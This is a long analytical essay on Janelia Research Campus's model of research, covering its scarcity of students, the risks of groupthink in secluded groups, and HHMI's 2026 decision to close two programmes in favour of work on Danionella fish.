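Rubin and O'Shea defend Janelia's decision to accept this loss, arguing that staff scientists suit collaborative, risky and long-term projects better than students and postdocs do, because their careers reward them for taking part. Students need results that an examiner can recognise as their own, and postdocs need papers that name them prominently. Janelia's staff scientists don't have tenure either, but they can stay for a long time and don't have to produce a thesis.

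One Janelia project team develops GCaMP, a family of proteins that make nerve cells light up when they are active. By 2019 Addgene, a repository that distributes biological materials, had sent out more than 4,800 copies of the DNA needed to make Janelia's versions. A student might well invent such a sensor, but making it dependable enough for hundreds of other laboratories takes repeated engineering and testing, little of which would look original in a thesis. Another team maps the wiring of the fly brain, which requires new methods of electron microscopy and image analysis. Rubin and O'Shea say that such teams are rare in universities because of how careers and funding work there.

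Ben Reinhardt makes the same case more bluntly. He runs Speculative Technologies, an organisation that tries to develop useful technologies before they are ready for investors. In an essay on universities, he writes that a company would soon fail if interns wrote most of its code, even with senior engineers supervising them. Graduate students are inexperienced, can take years to get up to speed, and then leave with knowledge that nobody has written down. In his example, a student has to make an enzyme 10% more efficient as one part of a larger system. The student notices the enzyme behaving strangely, spends weeks finding out why, and writes a paper about it. This is good science, but it doesn't produce the more efficient enzyme that the rest of the system needs.

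Reinhardt also thinks cheap student labour makes laboratories less efficient. Much research funding is earmarked for training, so a professor has little reason to buy or build equipment that would let fewer people do the work. His organisation competes with universities for this kind of research, so he has a stake in the argument. He limits the argument to building technology and accepts that universities are good at many inquiries into how nature works.

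According to Howie, Liu suggests that students may be better placed than others to work on long, risky projects, which would explain why they did so well in the most prestigious journals. This seems to contradict Rubin and O'Shea, but Liu may be talking about a different kind of risk. A student with five or six years of guaranteed support can pursue a strange result that may come to nothing, as long as something eventually makes a thesis, but is a bad choice to maintain a microscope that other people will depend on for 15 years. Janelia does both kinds of work. The case for staff scientists is strong for its project teams and weaker for its small laboratories, where people are supposed to try out unlikely ideas.

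### Feynman's argument for teaching

The best-known objection to research institutes without students came from the physicist Richard Feynman, who criticized the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. Two wealthy donors founded it in 1930, inspired by the education reformer Abraham Flexner, who, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, saw no need for students. Feynman was at Princeton University in the 1940s and saw how the eminent people at the Institute fared with no duties.

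In *The Dignified Professor* (1985), an extract from the memoir he wrote with Ralph Leighton, Feynman observes that ideas come irregularly. When research is going well, teaching is "the greatest pain in the neck in the world", but the periods without ideas are longer. During those periods, a scientist with no other duties has nothing to show for the day, begins to feel guilty or depressed, and still has no ideas, while a teacher can at least say that the class learned something.

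Teaching also let him go over elementary physics and look for a better way to present it, and he lost nothing if no new thought came. Students asked about problems he had once considered and given up on. "The questions of the students are often the source of new research," he writes. The students might not see the subtlety that interested him, but their questions came close enough to remind him of it.

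Feynman's own story supports only part of this argument. After the war he taught at Cornell, where he enjoyed his courses but couldn't start any research. He thought he was burned out, and understood only later how much time it takes to prepare good lectures. He recovered after the head of his laboratory told him that Cornell was satisfied with his teaching and that anything more was a matter of luck. Feynman decided that since he had a pleasant job teaching, he might as well do physics for fun. Soon afterwards he saw somebody throw a plate in the air in the cafeteria and worked out why it wobbled. That led him back to the work in quantum theory for which he later won the Nobel Prize.

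Teaching gave him a reason to feel that he was earning his salary, which fits his argument, but it also took up time he needed for research. He doesn't credit a student's question with getting him started again. The plate was a chance event in a shared dining room, and a similar event could happen in Janelia's cafeteria.

Janelia also differs from the institute he was criticising, whose members, he complained, had no contact with experimenters. Janelia expects its group leaders to do experiments themselves. A biologist with no new ideas can still improve a microscope or help with someone else's project, and Janelia counts such help in performance reviews. But its scientists may need the comfort of teaching more than most, because the founders deliberately sought ideas that would probably fail, and a group leader whose project has failed has no classes to teach while waiting for the next idea.

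More doctoral students would not fully answer Feynman's objection, because he was writing mainly about classes, where beginners ask about fundamentals. A doctoral student in a laboratory often works on a question that the supervisor helped choose. In a small survey of Quebec graduate students that Larivière cites, supervisors had helped define the project in more than 92% of cases. Larivière also cites a study of a physics laboratory where junior researchers' results were more precise than those of their seniors and often settled scientific controversies. Those results are a real intellectual contribution, but they come from careful work on existing questions, which a good postdoc could also do.

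To get the benefit Feynman described, a campus would have to let its scientists teach somewhere. The Institute for Advanced Study offered him a post split between the Institute and Princeton University so that he could teach. He thought the Institute's opinion of him was absurdly high and stayed at Cornell. A similar arrangement would be difficult at Janelia, because most of the universities that might want a lecturer are a long drive away.

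### Where new scientists come from

Students also gain a great deal from good scientists, and the evidence for this is stronger. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) also used the Nazi dismissals. Waldinger followed the careers of people who earned mathematics doctorates at German universities between 1923 and 1938, and compared departments that had lost professors with those that had not.

He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its members, and compared departments one standard deviation apart, a substantial but not extreme difference. Students in the better department were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. Their work also received 6.3 more lifetime citations, a large increase given that the average former student received about 11.

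This evidence concerns what a supervisor does for a student, so it doesn't show that Janelia's scientists would do better research with more students. It suggests that the students who could have worked with them lose something, and that biology may have less well-trained scientists later as a result. Rubin and O'Shea report that many of Janelia's recruits gave up tenured posts to come, and each of these moves took a potential supervisor away from a university that had students.

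The loss to biology must be tiny, because Janelia had only 41 laboratories in 2019. American universities can also usually replace a professor who leaves, unlike German universities in the 1930s. Rees regards separation from students as a serious drawback of standalone laboratories, but Rubin and O'Shea point out that biology already trains more people than it has faculty jobs for. Another campus producing dozens of doctorates would add to that surplus. This could be different in a small, young field such as AI alignment, where short programmes outside universities do some of the training and a single campus could employ a large share of the people able to supervise students.

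Janelia's main reply is that it helps young scientists at a later stage. A fifth of its group leaders came directly from graduate training, which would be about eight people if that share held among the 41 in 2019. Most biologists spend years as postdocs in someone else's laboratory before running their own. Rubin and O'Shea say that these early recruits have done well, and they hope that hiring people sooner will bring in more women and members of other groups who often leave research before they can apply for such posts. Janelia has also hired "brilliant misfits" for whom a university would probably be a poor fit.

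The reply is a good one for the careers of those eight or so people, but it also shows how much Janelia depends on the universities that trained them. Rubin and O'Shea add that people who are ready to lead a laboratory without postdoctoral experience rarely put themselves forward, so Janelia has to look for them. Professors in a university department see dozens of doctoral students at work every day and can judge which are ready, but Janelia has about 19 of its own and must rely on professors elsewhere to recommend others.

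The students who do come may get unusually good training. According to Johns Hopkins' *Janelia Research Campus*, they can work directly with the people who build microscopes, sensors and software, and adapt new tools to their own projects. They can also live on campus. Larivière found that students in Quebec who published more during their doctorates also published more afterwards, although the ablest students would probably have published more in both periods wherever they studied.

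Postdocs do more than students to connect Janelia with other institutions. Janelia had about 95 postdocs in 2019. If each stayed about five years, some 19 would leave every year, compared with two or three students finishing doctorates. Rubin and O'Shea expect former postdocs and group leaders to change the places that hire them and to help Janelia find recruits. The campus can therefore have a wide network with hardly any students. But postdocs arrive with training and contacts from elsewhere, so earning a doctorate at Janelia would probably create a closer tie to the campus. Rubin, for example, modelled Janelia partly on the laboratory where he had earned his doctorate.

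### How other institutes get students

An institute that wants more students than Janelia has can award its own degrees, as Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, Scripps Research in California and the Stowers Institute in Missouri do. They choose their own students, decide what to teach them and don't have to share appointments with a university. But state authorities and accrediting bodies scrutinize them and expect a curriculum and proper procedures for examining students. Some scientists must also teach, sit on thesis committees and run admissions. Rubin built Janelia to free people from such duties, so a graduate school would bring back some of that work. It would also need enough students each year to make the courses worthwhile.

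The Whitehead Institute for Biomedical Research, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attached itself to MIT. Its founder, the businessman Edwin Whitehead, wanted an independent institute with the advantages of a university. One day in October 1980, he discussed the plan with MIT and then, over dinner, with the dean of Harvard Medical School. Whitehead (1980) noted in a memorandum that MIT had no objection to an independent board but would like one or two seats on it. The main difficulty was finding land on the campus. In a memorandum on the dinner, he wrote that Harvard would insist on its normal search procedures for senior scientists with joint appointments. This would have given Harvard a large say in whom his institute could hire.

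Whitehead chose MIT, where the plan divided the faculty. The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Faculty Debates Proposed Facility* reported in 1981 that he was offering $127 million, including $20 million for the institute's building and $100 million for its later endowment. He would also give the institute $5 million a year to operate until the endowment replaced that income. MIT would receive $7.5 million for unforeseen costs. Critics asked whether the institute's scientists would get special treatment in MIT's tenure decisions, and whether they would feel more loyal to the institute than to the university. Francis Low, MIT's provost, acknowledged "some difficulties" but thought the benefits clearly outweighed them.

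The critics had a point, since a donor who pays for professors can influence which subjects a department covers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (1)* (1981), MIT was said to have preferred a gift it could spend as it liked, but it agreed to give tenured professorships to scientists whom a separate institute would in effect employ. Under that compromise, the Whitehead Institute (2025) still selects its faculty jointly with MIT's biology department and is solely responsible for their salaries and research.

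Under this arrangement the institute keeps control of its money but can't hire a scientist whom the biology department rejects, and the department must share its choice of professors with an outside body. Tenure would be a further obstacle for Janelia, because its founders wanted high turnover and a university that had given Janelia's scientists tenured professorships would have no reason to push them out. The department would also judge candidates by the academic standards that Rubin was trying to escape. But a second group of judges makes it harder for an institute to hire only people who share its leaders' views.

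Whitehead's scientists can teach and supervise students at MIT without moving their laboratories because the two are in the same city. A campus an hour or more from its partner university could offer joint appointments, but travel would take up much of the time the campus was meant to save its scientists.

Janelia's joint programmes avoid most of these commitments. Janelia still hires whom it likes, for as long as it likes, in the subjects it has chosen, and its scientists don't have to run a graduate school. In exchange, it gives up control over the supply of students. Johns Hopkins admits them and awards their degrees. It also sets their minimum pay, subject to an agreement with the PhD students' union. Once admitted, students can choose a laboratory in Baltimore instead of one at Janelia. If Johns Hopkins admits few students, Janelia will therefore have few, however many its group leaders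 would like to train.

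## Do secluded research groups come to think alike?

Janelia chooses everyone on its campus except the students, whom Johns Hopkins admits. It hires scientists who already like its way of working, has them concentrate on a few problems and houses many of them on a remote site. Critics expect people in such a place to agree too readily, a danger they usually call groupthink.

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in a 1971 magazine article. He based it on case studies of American policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor. As Aldag explains in *Groupthink* (2022), Janis believed that members of a close-knit group can come to want agreement so much that they stop criticising the group's plans. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who objects, and wrongly assume that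 everyone else is convinced. The group then looks at only a few options and makes no plans for failure.

Janis thought groupthink required more than closeness. Some of his other conditions, little contact with outsiders and a shared background and ideology, resemble features of a remote campus. But he also thought groupthink required severe stress, as when advisers face a military threat and see little hope of finding a better plan than their leader's. Scientists with five years to try out an idea are rarely in that position. Many people, including some critics of AI safety research, now use "groupthink" to mean only that a group agrees too easily.

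### The evidence for groupthink

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in the theory's first 25 years. Experiments rarely reproduced the full pattern that Janis described. Aldag cites a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two of them, and seven others had significant results in the opposite direction.

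Closeness, which Janis considered essential to groupthink, does little harm in laboratory experiments. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies of group decisions. Some compared groups of friends with strangers, and others trained leaders to push a particular solution. In three of the studies, members of close-knit groups held back their doubts less than members of looser groups did. If the same is true at Janelia, eating and living together may make its scientists more willing to criticise one another's work.

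Leaders mattered more. In experiments, groups whose leaders pushed a favoured solution generally mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer options, but Turner and Pratkanis point out that several of these studies did not find worse decisions.

Only one of the 11 studies looked at insulation, the condition that matters most for a remote campus. Insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis would have predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, the opposite of what he expected. Case studies support the theory a little more. Esser reports that McCauley (1989) re-examined eight decisions from Janis's own cases and concluded that insulation, similarity among members and a leader with a favourite option predicted groupthink better than the group's closeness did. But eight decisions are very few, and Janis had used the same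 cases to build his theory.

### Hiring people who already agree

A campus can also become an intellectual monoculture without any groupthink. Suppose a director hires 40 scientists who each concluded, independently and for good reasons, that the best way to understand the brain is to map its wiring. None of them has to suppress a doubt, and they may argue fiercely about how to make the map, but nobody on the campus is trying another approach. Encouraging people to speak up would not help, because they do agree.

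Janelia hires for fit, mainly with its way of working. A scientist who enjoys small groups and shared projects could hold almost any view about how the brain works. Its recruits also come from several disciplines, and some from industry.

Working on the same problems probably does more than seclusion to make researchers think alike. Rubin and O'Shea write that small laboratories can be "disproportionately effective" when they share a few difficult goals. A group of five can rarely develop its own microscope, sensors and software, but it can be much more ambitious if the group next door has already built something it can use. That is more likely when both groups study the same kind of nerve circuit.

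The same arrangement may discourage dissent. Someone who thinks a shared problem isn't worth studying, or that everyone is approaching it the wrong way, has little reason to apply. Janelia rewards help with colleagues' projects and gives no tenure, so a group leader who comes to think the common approach is mistaken may need the goodwill of people who have spent years on it. Senior group leaders also help recruit their junior colleagues, so their tastes can influence who is hired next. Janelia's scientists may argue freely despite these incentives.

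Hiring by outsiders would not necessarily bring in more variety. Bradke, Maartens and Teichmann compare two ways of recruiting in *Key attributes of successful research institutes* (2023), an essay based on their experience of working at and reviewing such institutes. The Wellcome Sanger Institute in England largely does its own hiring, while the European Molecular Biology Laboratory draws its hiring committees from scientists in many countries. An institute that hires for itself can move quickly, but its leaders' biases may go unchallenged. Outside committees are more objective, but their consensus decisions can favour orthodox candidates, so an eccentric scientist may have a better chance with one enthusiastic director.

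Turnover can also limit how much researchers come to think alike. Bradke and colleagues think institutes without tenure may avoid intellectual stagnation because new people keep arriving. In 2019 Janelia planned to go further and close each research area after 15 years. It would eventually have three areas and replace one every five years. Rubin and O'Shea wanted to stop the campus drifting towards conventional research. Closing an area would also break up a group that had come to think alike, but its members could have worked together for up to 15 years by then.

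### How sensible people mislead one another

A community can settle on a wrong answer even when its members reason well and have no wish to conform. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey of research on how ideas spread, the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives the example of a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag.

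Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth has drawn two blue marbles and one red. She knows that the first speaker must have drawn at least two red marbles, so their two draws combined contain at least as many red marbles as blue. The next two announcements slightly strengthen the case for red. She says red too, and so does everyone after her. Nobody else learns about her two blue marbles. The group can therefore agree on the wrong colour even if its members' combined draws pointed to the right one.

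Laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way, though some participants trust their own draw instead of following the others, which helps the people who come after them. In other experiments that Zollman reviews, people discussed an estimate, and those with the most connections pulled the group towards their own first guesses. On a small campus, a respected scientist whom everyone meets at lunch could unintentionally have the same effect.

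Showing everyone the marbles would solve the problem in the first example, and scientists do something similar when they publish their data. But a community that shares all its evidence can still be misled, because researchers' beliefs affect which experiments they do next. Zollman showed this in an earlier paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

He imagines four medical researchers who can use an old treatment or a new one. They already know how often the old one works, so using it again teaches them nothing about the new one. They start with different estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better: 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses whichever treatment seems better, so only the last two try the new one. It really is better, but both get disappointing results. Each result would have a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment were better and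 a 60% chance if it were worse.

All four researchers see both results and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule. Each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher started at 66%, or odds of about 1.94 to 1. The two disappointing results reduce those odds to 0.86 to 1, or 46%. The other three researchers end up between 18% and 32%. Since none of them now thinks the new treatment is better, they all stop using it and never get evidence that could change their minds.

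The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 56% and tried the new treatment again. Later results could then have corrected the mistake.

Zollman then simulated communities of three to ten researchers, running each simulation 10,000 times. Communities in which each person saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better method more often than those in which everyone saw all the results. He also tried every possible network of up to six people. Among the six-person networks, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure. Groups with fewer links learned more reliably but more slowly, because having fewer links delayed good results as well as misleading ones.

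The researchers in this model care only about which method works. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) adds a preference for doing what one's neighbours do, which is closer to the everyday idea of groupthink. One possible outcome is a lasting split, in which parts of the community hold different beliefs and keep using different methods.

### When fewer links help

Zollman's result depends heavily on the numbers he chose. In his model, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model with many other values. They started with ten researchers who each tried their preferred method 1,000 times per round. The sparsely connected community was less than two percentage points more reliable than the fully connected one when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and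 there was no difference when it succeeded 52.5% of the time.

Larger communities also benefited less from sparse connections. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community found the better method in 99.12% of runs, and the sparse one found it in every run. But the sparse community took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected one.

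Fewer links therefore help only when a community is small, has little data and is comparing methods of nearly equal merit. Otherwise they only slow everyone down. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, but it did in a related one whose researchers often tried the option they thought was worse. The team also considers these models too simple to show which real communities would benefit from fewer links.

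Some ambitious science probably resembles Zollman's model, because a project that takes years to show results produces little data about its method, and few groups may be working on it. But real scientists, unlike those in the model, can return to an idea that everyone has abandoned. A new student who never saw the disappointing results, or doesn't believe them, may decide to try again, but Janelia has few such students.

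Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better solutions than isolation. Researchers can demand more data before they give up on a method, or some of them can stubbornly keep working on the one that looks worse, while everyone still sees all the results. Zollman notes in his survey that too few people volunteer to be stubborn, because they bear the burden of work that benefits everybody. A donor can pay them to do it, as HHMI set out to do at Janelia by supporting long shots. Such funding could protect an unpopular method anywhere, including in a university town.

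### One community or four

Having separate communities could make a field less likely to lose a good method. Suppose early results have a 20% chance of misleading a community into dropping the better of two methods. If the whole field is one community, it loses that method 20% of the time. If the field consists of four communities that judge independently, the chance that all four drop it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

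Real communities are not fully independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all four follow one shared result, such as a famous paper, and that this result misleads them 20% of the time. This adds 2 percentage points to the risk that all four fail together. In the other 90% of cases, they fail together 0.16% of the time, which adds 0.14 points. The total is about 2.1%, 13 times the risk if they were fully independent but still far below 20%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared result, so adding a fifth community would barely reduce it.

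These figures overstate the benefit of separation, because dividing a field also makes each community smaller, and in the simulations small communities make more mistakes than large ones. If each of four communities had a 40% chance of dropping the better method, all four would drop it 2.6% of the time even if they were completely independent.

Separate communities also spend longer disagreeing. If each of four independent communities has a 20% risk of dropping the better method, there is a 59% chance that at least one will drop it and have to learn from the others that it was wrong. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* argues more generally that the mechanisms that keep researchers pursuing different approaches can also delay agreement on a successful theory. If patients are waiting for a treatment, the delay may do more harm than the occasional mistake.

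### Groups that meet occasionally

In one experiment, separation also helped real people solve problems. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had 144 students in Montpellier, France, play a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 attempts to develop a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Some combinations unlocked a new ingredient that allowed better remedies. Players could follow two separate series of discoveries, but to get past the third step they had to combine the third new ingredient from each.

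In 12 of the groups, every player saw the other five players' remedies after each attempt. In the other 12, players worked in three pairs and, for the first 36 attempts, saw only their partner's remedies. After that, individual players visited other pairs for three attempts at a time.

The fully connected groups did better at first. But players copied a useful new ingredient within two attempts almost 70% of the time, so whole groups soon followed the same series. None of the 12 fully connected groups completed both series. Seven of the 12 groups that worked in pairs did, and all seven then combined the two to make something more advanced. In three of the five that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same series, so they had nothing to combine after the visits.

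Derex and Boyd designed their remedy game to require two lines of work, and well-connected groups can do better at other tasks. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, which they discuss, players searched a map for the most valuable spot, and the more connected groups were better at finding it. Players stuck in a poor area of the map could jump to any other part, whereas players in the remedy game who wanted to switch to the other series had to go back to its less rewarding early steps.

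Copying was also effortless in the remedy game, whereas real techniques are harder to pass on, and a small isolated group may lose a skill when someone leaves. Derex and Boyd therefore expect intermediate contact to work best outside the laboratory. Derex, Perreault and Boyd later reached the same conclusion in *Divide and conquer* (2018).

The student pairs benefited from their separation only because people later moved between them. At Janelia, conference guests, long-term visitors and departing group leaders can carry ideas in or out. But the pairs spent half the game without seeing any other pair's work, whereas Janelia's scientists can read everyone's published results from their first day. A remote campus therefore separates its scientists much less than the game separated the pairs, unless the scientists also ignore what other people publish.

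### Independent teams and reliable results

Published research also offers some evidence that independent teams are valuable. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tested 51,292 claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. It compared them with a large set of experiments in which robots had exposed cells to thousands of chemicals. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction. The experiments replicated 55.6% of the claims, compared with the 50.3% expected by chance.

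To see whether the type of community mattered, they took 2,493 claims that several papers supported and that concerned effects the robots had found consistently. They measured how far a few authors dominated the papers on each claim. The odds that a claim would replicate were 0.36 times as high in the most centralised communities as in the least centralised. For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had a 70% chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have a 46% chance. A widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim reported in a single paper.

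When two papers on the same claim shared an author, they also agreed more often, reporting the same direction of effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. The shared authors may have repeated a mistake or been reluctant to contradict themselves. They may also have used the same kind of cells and the same dose both times, in which case agreement would be expected.

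This study cannot prove that centralisation made the claims less reliable. It also did not measure location, so the few people who dominate the papers on a given drug and gene could work on different continents. The results support having several independent teams study a question, wherever those teams are. The community around a claim would be centralised if only Janelia's scientists had tested it and most of them had written papers together. But if they checked a university laboratory's claim, they would make the community around that claim less centralised.

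Sharing methods can also make teams less independent of one another. Danchev and colleagues found that claims were more likely to replicate when the papers supporting them used different methods, although this made little further difference once they accounted for centralisation and the amount of support. Janelia's success as a toolmaker could be a disadvantage, because hundreds of laboratories use its sensors and dyes, and an unnoticed flaw in one could mislead all its users in the same way, however far apart they are.

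### Similar inside, different outside

If Janelia follows the pattern that Catalini found in Paris, its laboratories' research interests will grow more alike and less like those of their former university colleagues. Separation can therefore reduce the variety of ideas on a campus while increasing it in the field as a whole.

The field gains only if scientists elsewhere eventually hear about the campus's results and believe them. Several models in Zollman's survey end with separate camps that trust their own members and discount everyone else. A campus that sets itself apart from academic culture runs some risk of this split. Janelia's tools have probably protected it, because sceptics can order a sensor and test it themselves. They would find it harder to check a new theory of how the brain works.

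A campus's share of its field also matters. Plenty of researchers outside Janelia can correct its mistakes, but few could do so for a campus that employed most of the people in a small field. If that campus's leaders also decided what everyone there worked on, a single misjudgement could mislead most of the field.

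## What happens when one leadership chooses the subjects?

HHMI's leaders decide which subjects Janelia studies. They have made that choice several times since 2004, by different methods. In June 2026 they dropped two subjects they had planned to support for 15 years each. Scientists who had come to work on those subjects had no other source of research money.

### Fixed terms and open competitions

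HHMI chose Janelia's first two subjects, nerve circuits and imaging, after workshops with outside researchers in 2004. It thought other funders gave both subjects too little support, given their potential. HHMI added later subjects on no fixed schedule. The cell biology of neurons, one of the ideas HHMI credits to workshops held around 2011, became a programme five years later. Janelia (2016) announced that Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz would join it after running a research section at the US National Institutes of Health for 23 years.

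The plan to give each subject 15 years dates from 2017, according to Janelia's *About Us*. Rubin and O'Shea explained the reasoning two years later. They argued that Janelia should eventually leave every subject. If it succeeded in opening one up, other funders would become interested and university scientists could take over. If it made no progress in a reasonable time, it should admit defeat. They thought nobody could predict the right moment to leave, or even recognise it when it came, so they fixed the term in advance. They chose 15 years after seeing how far the original subjects had come in 12.

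A fixed term also lets scientists plan. Rubin and O'Shea expected the deadline to create urgency, and thought other institutions would compete to hire scientists from a successful area as its term neared its end. They acknowledged turnover on this scale would be hard to manage gracefully, and that Janelia might give up productive programmes for new ideas that came to nothing.

The other part of the plan was to let outsiders propose the subjects. "We do not claim unusual ability to recognize areas worthy of pursuit," Rubin and O'Shea wrote. They made an exception for the first new area, mechanistic cognitive neuroscience, which studies how brain circuits make thought possible. HHMI created it in 2019 by reorganising Janelia's existing brain research and picked its founding scientists from group leaders already on campus. Open competitions would decide the second area in 2019–20 and the third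 about five years later.

For the first competition, HHMI's *Research Head/Senior Group Leader, Janelia Research Campus* offered about $250 million over 15 years, or just under $17 million a year. The winner would lead up to four other senior group leaders and eight to ten junior ones. Entrants initially needed only a two-page proposal. A board of scientists from universities, private institutions and industry would help HHMI choose semi-finalists, who could hold workshops at Janelia before submitting 12 pages and presenting their ideas at a symposium in March 2020. The competition gave HHMI's leaders more ideas to choose from, but they would still make the final decision after hearing the board's recommendations.

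### An inside choice

Ron Vale, a cell biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, became Janelia's director during the competition. UCSF's *Ron Vale Named to Senior Leadership of Howard Hughes Medical Institute* reported that he would guide the selection. In October 2020, Janelia (2020) announced that the new area would be 4D cellular physiology, the study of how cells are built and how they interact inside living tissue. Vale, Lippincott-Schwartz and Nelson Spruston, who all already worked at Janelia, would lead the planning. The announcement named no outside winner.

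The subject was close to the director's own field, though the competition may still have influenced the choice. The pandemic could also have disrupted the process, since it was closing American campuses just as the symposium was due to take place. Vale told the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) newsletter that he and Lippincott-Schwartz were "personally interested in taking on this challenge", even late in their careers. Their enthusiasm had some advantages, because leaders who know a subject well can judge recruits and attract good ones. But they would have found it harder to recognise a better proposal from an unfamiliar field.

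Outside scientists helped to plan the programme after HHMI had chosen it. Janelia held at least nine online workshops on topics such as tumours, the linings of organs and communication between brain and body. Scientists from Harvard, New York University and Stanford organised one of them without anyone from Janelia. In 2004, such workshops came before the decision and helped HHMI choose between subjects. This time, participants could influence only which questions Janelia would pursue within the subject HHMI had already chosen.

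In June 2022, Janelia (2022) introduced the programme's first eight recruits, two of them senior. Of the six junior group leaders, four were postdocs and one was a graduate fellow, so most were about to run a laboratory for the first time. Janelia planned to hire seven more. The programme was due to start that September, so it should have lasted until 2037.

### The switch to a transparent fish

In June 2026 Janelia announced that it would concentrate on *Danionella*, a tiny, transparent fish, and build an "AI-in-the-loop" tool to help scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. McMurray reported that, to make room, it would close both 15-year programmes and phase out work on rodents. Of the two programmes, mechanistic cognitive neuroscience had run for seven years and 4D cellular physiology for less than four.

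*Danionella* attracts researchers because they could watch its whole adult brain at work. It stays transparent for life and has no top to its skull, whereas a fruit fly's brain has an opaque covering and a zebrafish, the usual alternative, is transparent only as a larva. According to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, an adult has about 650,000 neurons, eight times as many as the larval zebrafish in which Janelia's scientists have already recorded large numbers of cells at once. Researchers now often have to hold the fish still, but Janelia wants to record from fish swimming freely, which will take a microscope that can pick out single cells in a moving animal. The AI tool is needed because the recordings would produce more data than people could examine unaided. HHMI is also spending on AI elsewhere, with $500 million planned over a decade, according to Janelia.

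Janelia's leaders expect the number of scientists working on the fish to rise from about ten to 100 or more, and they are tripling the space for fish to 6,000 square feet. This is a very large commitment to an animal that biologists recognised as a separate species only in 2021. Rubin, now Janelia's head of biology, conceded in *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies to tiny fish* (Hamilton, 2026) that the project may fail. O'Shea said she would be "ecstatic" if in ten years they understood one complex behaviour, such as how the fish swim together in a school, but the two programmes that HHMI has just cancelled each ran for less than ten years.

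Six to eight rodent laboratories must close. Their leaders have about three years to finish their projects and find other posts, and Janelia plans to give each $1 million in transition funding. Spruston, who helped plan 4D cellular physiology in 2020 and is now Janelia's director, told McMurray that other laboratories could change their research to fit the new projects. Fruit flies and larval zebrafish will serve as test animals for the new technology, but Spruston said it was too early to know whether Janelia would later phase them out too.

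These terms are roughly similar to what Janelia offered before. In 2019, a group leader who failed the review at ten years could expect two years of transitional funding, worth about $1.5 million. The scientists leaving now will get less money at the end but more notice. Group leaders who reached ten years could also compete for a "transfer ticket" to move to another institution as an HHMI investigator. Rubin and O'Shea valued this because it separated judging a scientist's quality from deciding whether Janelia should stay in the scientist's subject. Scientists recruited in 2022 will have been at Janelia for only about seven years when their three years of notice run out, so they would not reach the ten years needed to compete under the original rules.

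The decision harmed some researchers more than others, partly because of which animal they had chosen to study. Janelia hired Chie Satou into its mechanistic cognitive neuroscience programme to study how circuits in the fish brain carry out cognitive computations, and she took the published photographs of *Danionella*. A colleague in the same programme who had studied similar questions in mice might have done equally good work and still have to leave.

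### Why the scientists had so little protection

Two scientists who must leave told McMurray that they felt betrayed. One, a group leader in mechanistic cognitive neuroscience, said, "All promises of long-term stability have been broken." The other, a scientist in 4D cellular physiology, no longer trusts HHMI because it could change its mind at any moment. Two people can't speak for everyone who must leave, and angry people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the group leader also described a practical problem that follows directly from Janelia's design.

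Janelia frees its scientists from the pressure to publish, so a new group leader can spend the first few years building equipment and setting up difficult experiments. One group leader said that four or five years had been enough to get set up but not to produce papers that other people could appreciate. Janelia also forbids outside grants, so its scientists can't win the early-career awards that help their contemporaries at universities get established. They have no tenure either. They may never miss any of these things while HHMI supports their subject, but when it stops, they must compete for jobs against people who have publications and grants.

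A simplified example shows how depending on one funder changes the risk. Suppose a university scientist has three grants from separate funders, and each funder has a 20% chance of dropping her work in the next few years. If they decide independently, she has a 49% chance of losing at least one grant but only a 0.8% chance of losing all three. A Janelia scientist whose single funder has the same 20% chance of dropping her work is less likely to suffer any interruption, but 25 times as likely to lose everything. The example understates the risk at universities, since many young professors have only one large grant and funders tend to follow the same fashions. Still, a professor who loses every grant usually keeps her post for a while and can apply for more, whereas at Janelia the employer and the funder are the same organisation.

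Dependence on HHMI may also make people reluctant to criticise it. Both scientists asked McMurray for anonymity because they feared retaliation. HHMI supports investigators elsewhere too, so people who leave Janelia may still want its money. Scientists who are afraid to criticise a decision in public may also have hesitated to object inside the campus before it was made, when their objections could have been useful.

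In HHMI's favour, the 15 years applied to research areas, and Janelia had never offered anyone a job for that long. Group leaders had five-year contracts that Janelia could choose not to renew. With three years' notice, someone who arrived in 2022 can stay until about 2029, longer than the first contract. But they will spend part of those last years looking for work and moving a laboratory, and will find it harder to recruit postdocs to a group that is about to close. The scientists were also entitled to consider the 15 years when they decided to come, because a renewable contract is worth more in a subject with a decade left than in one that may disappear before the first review.

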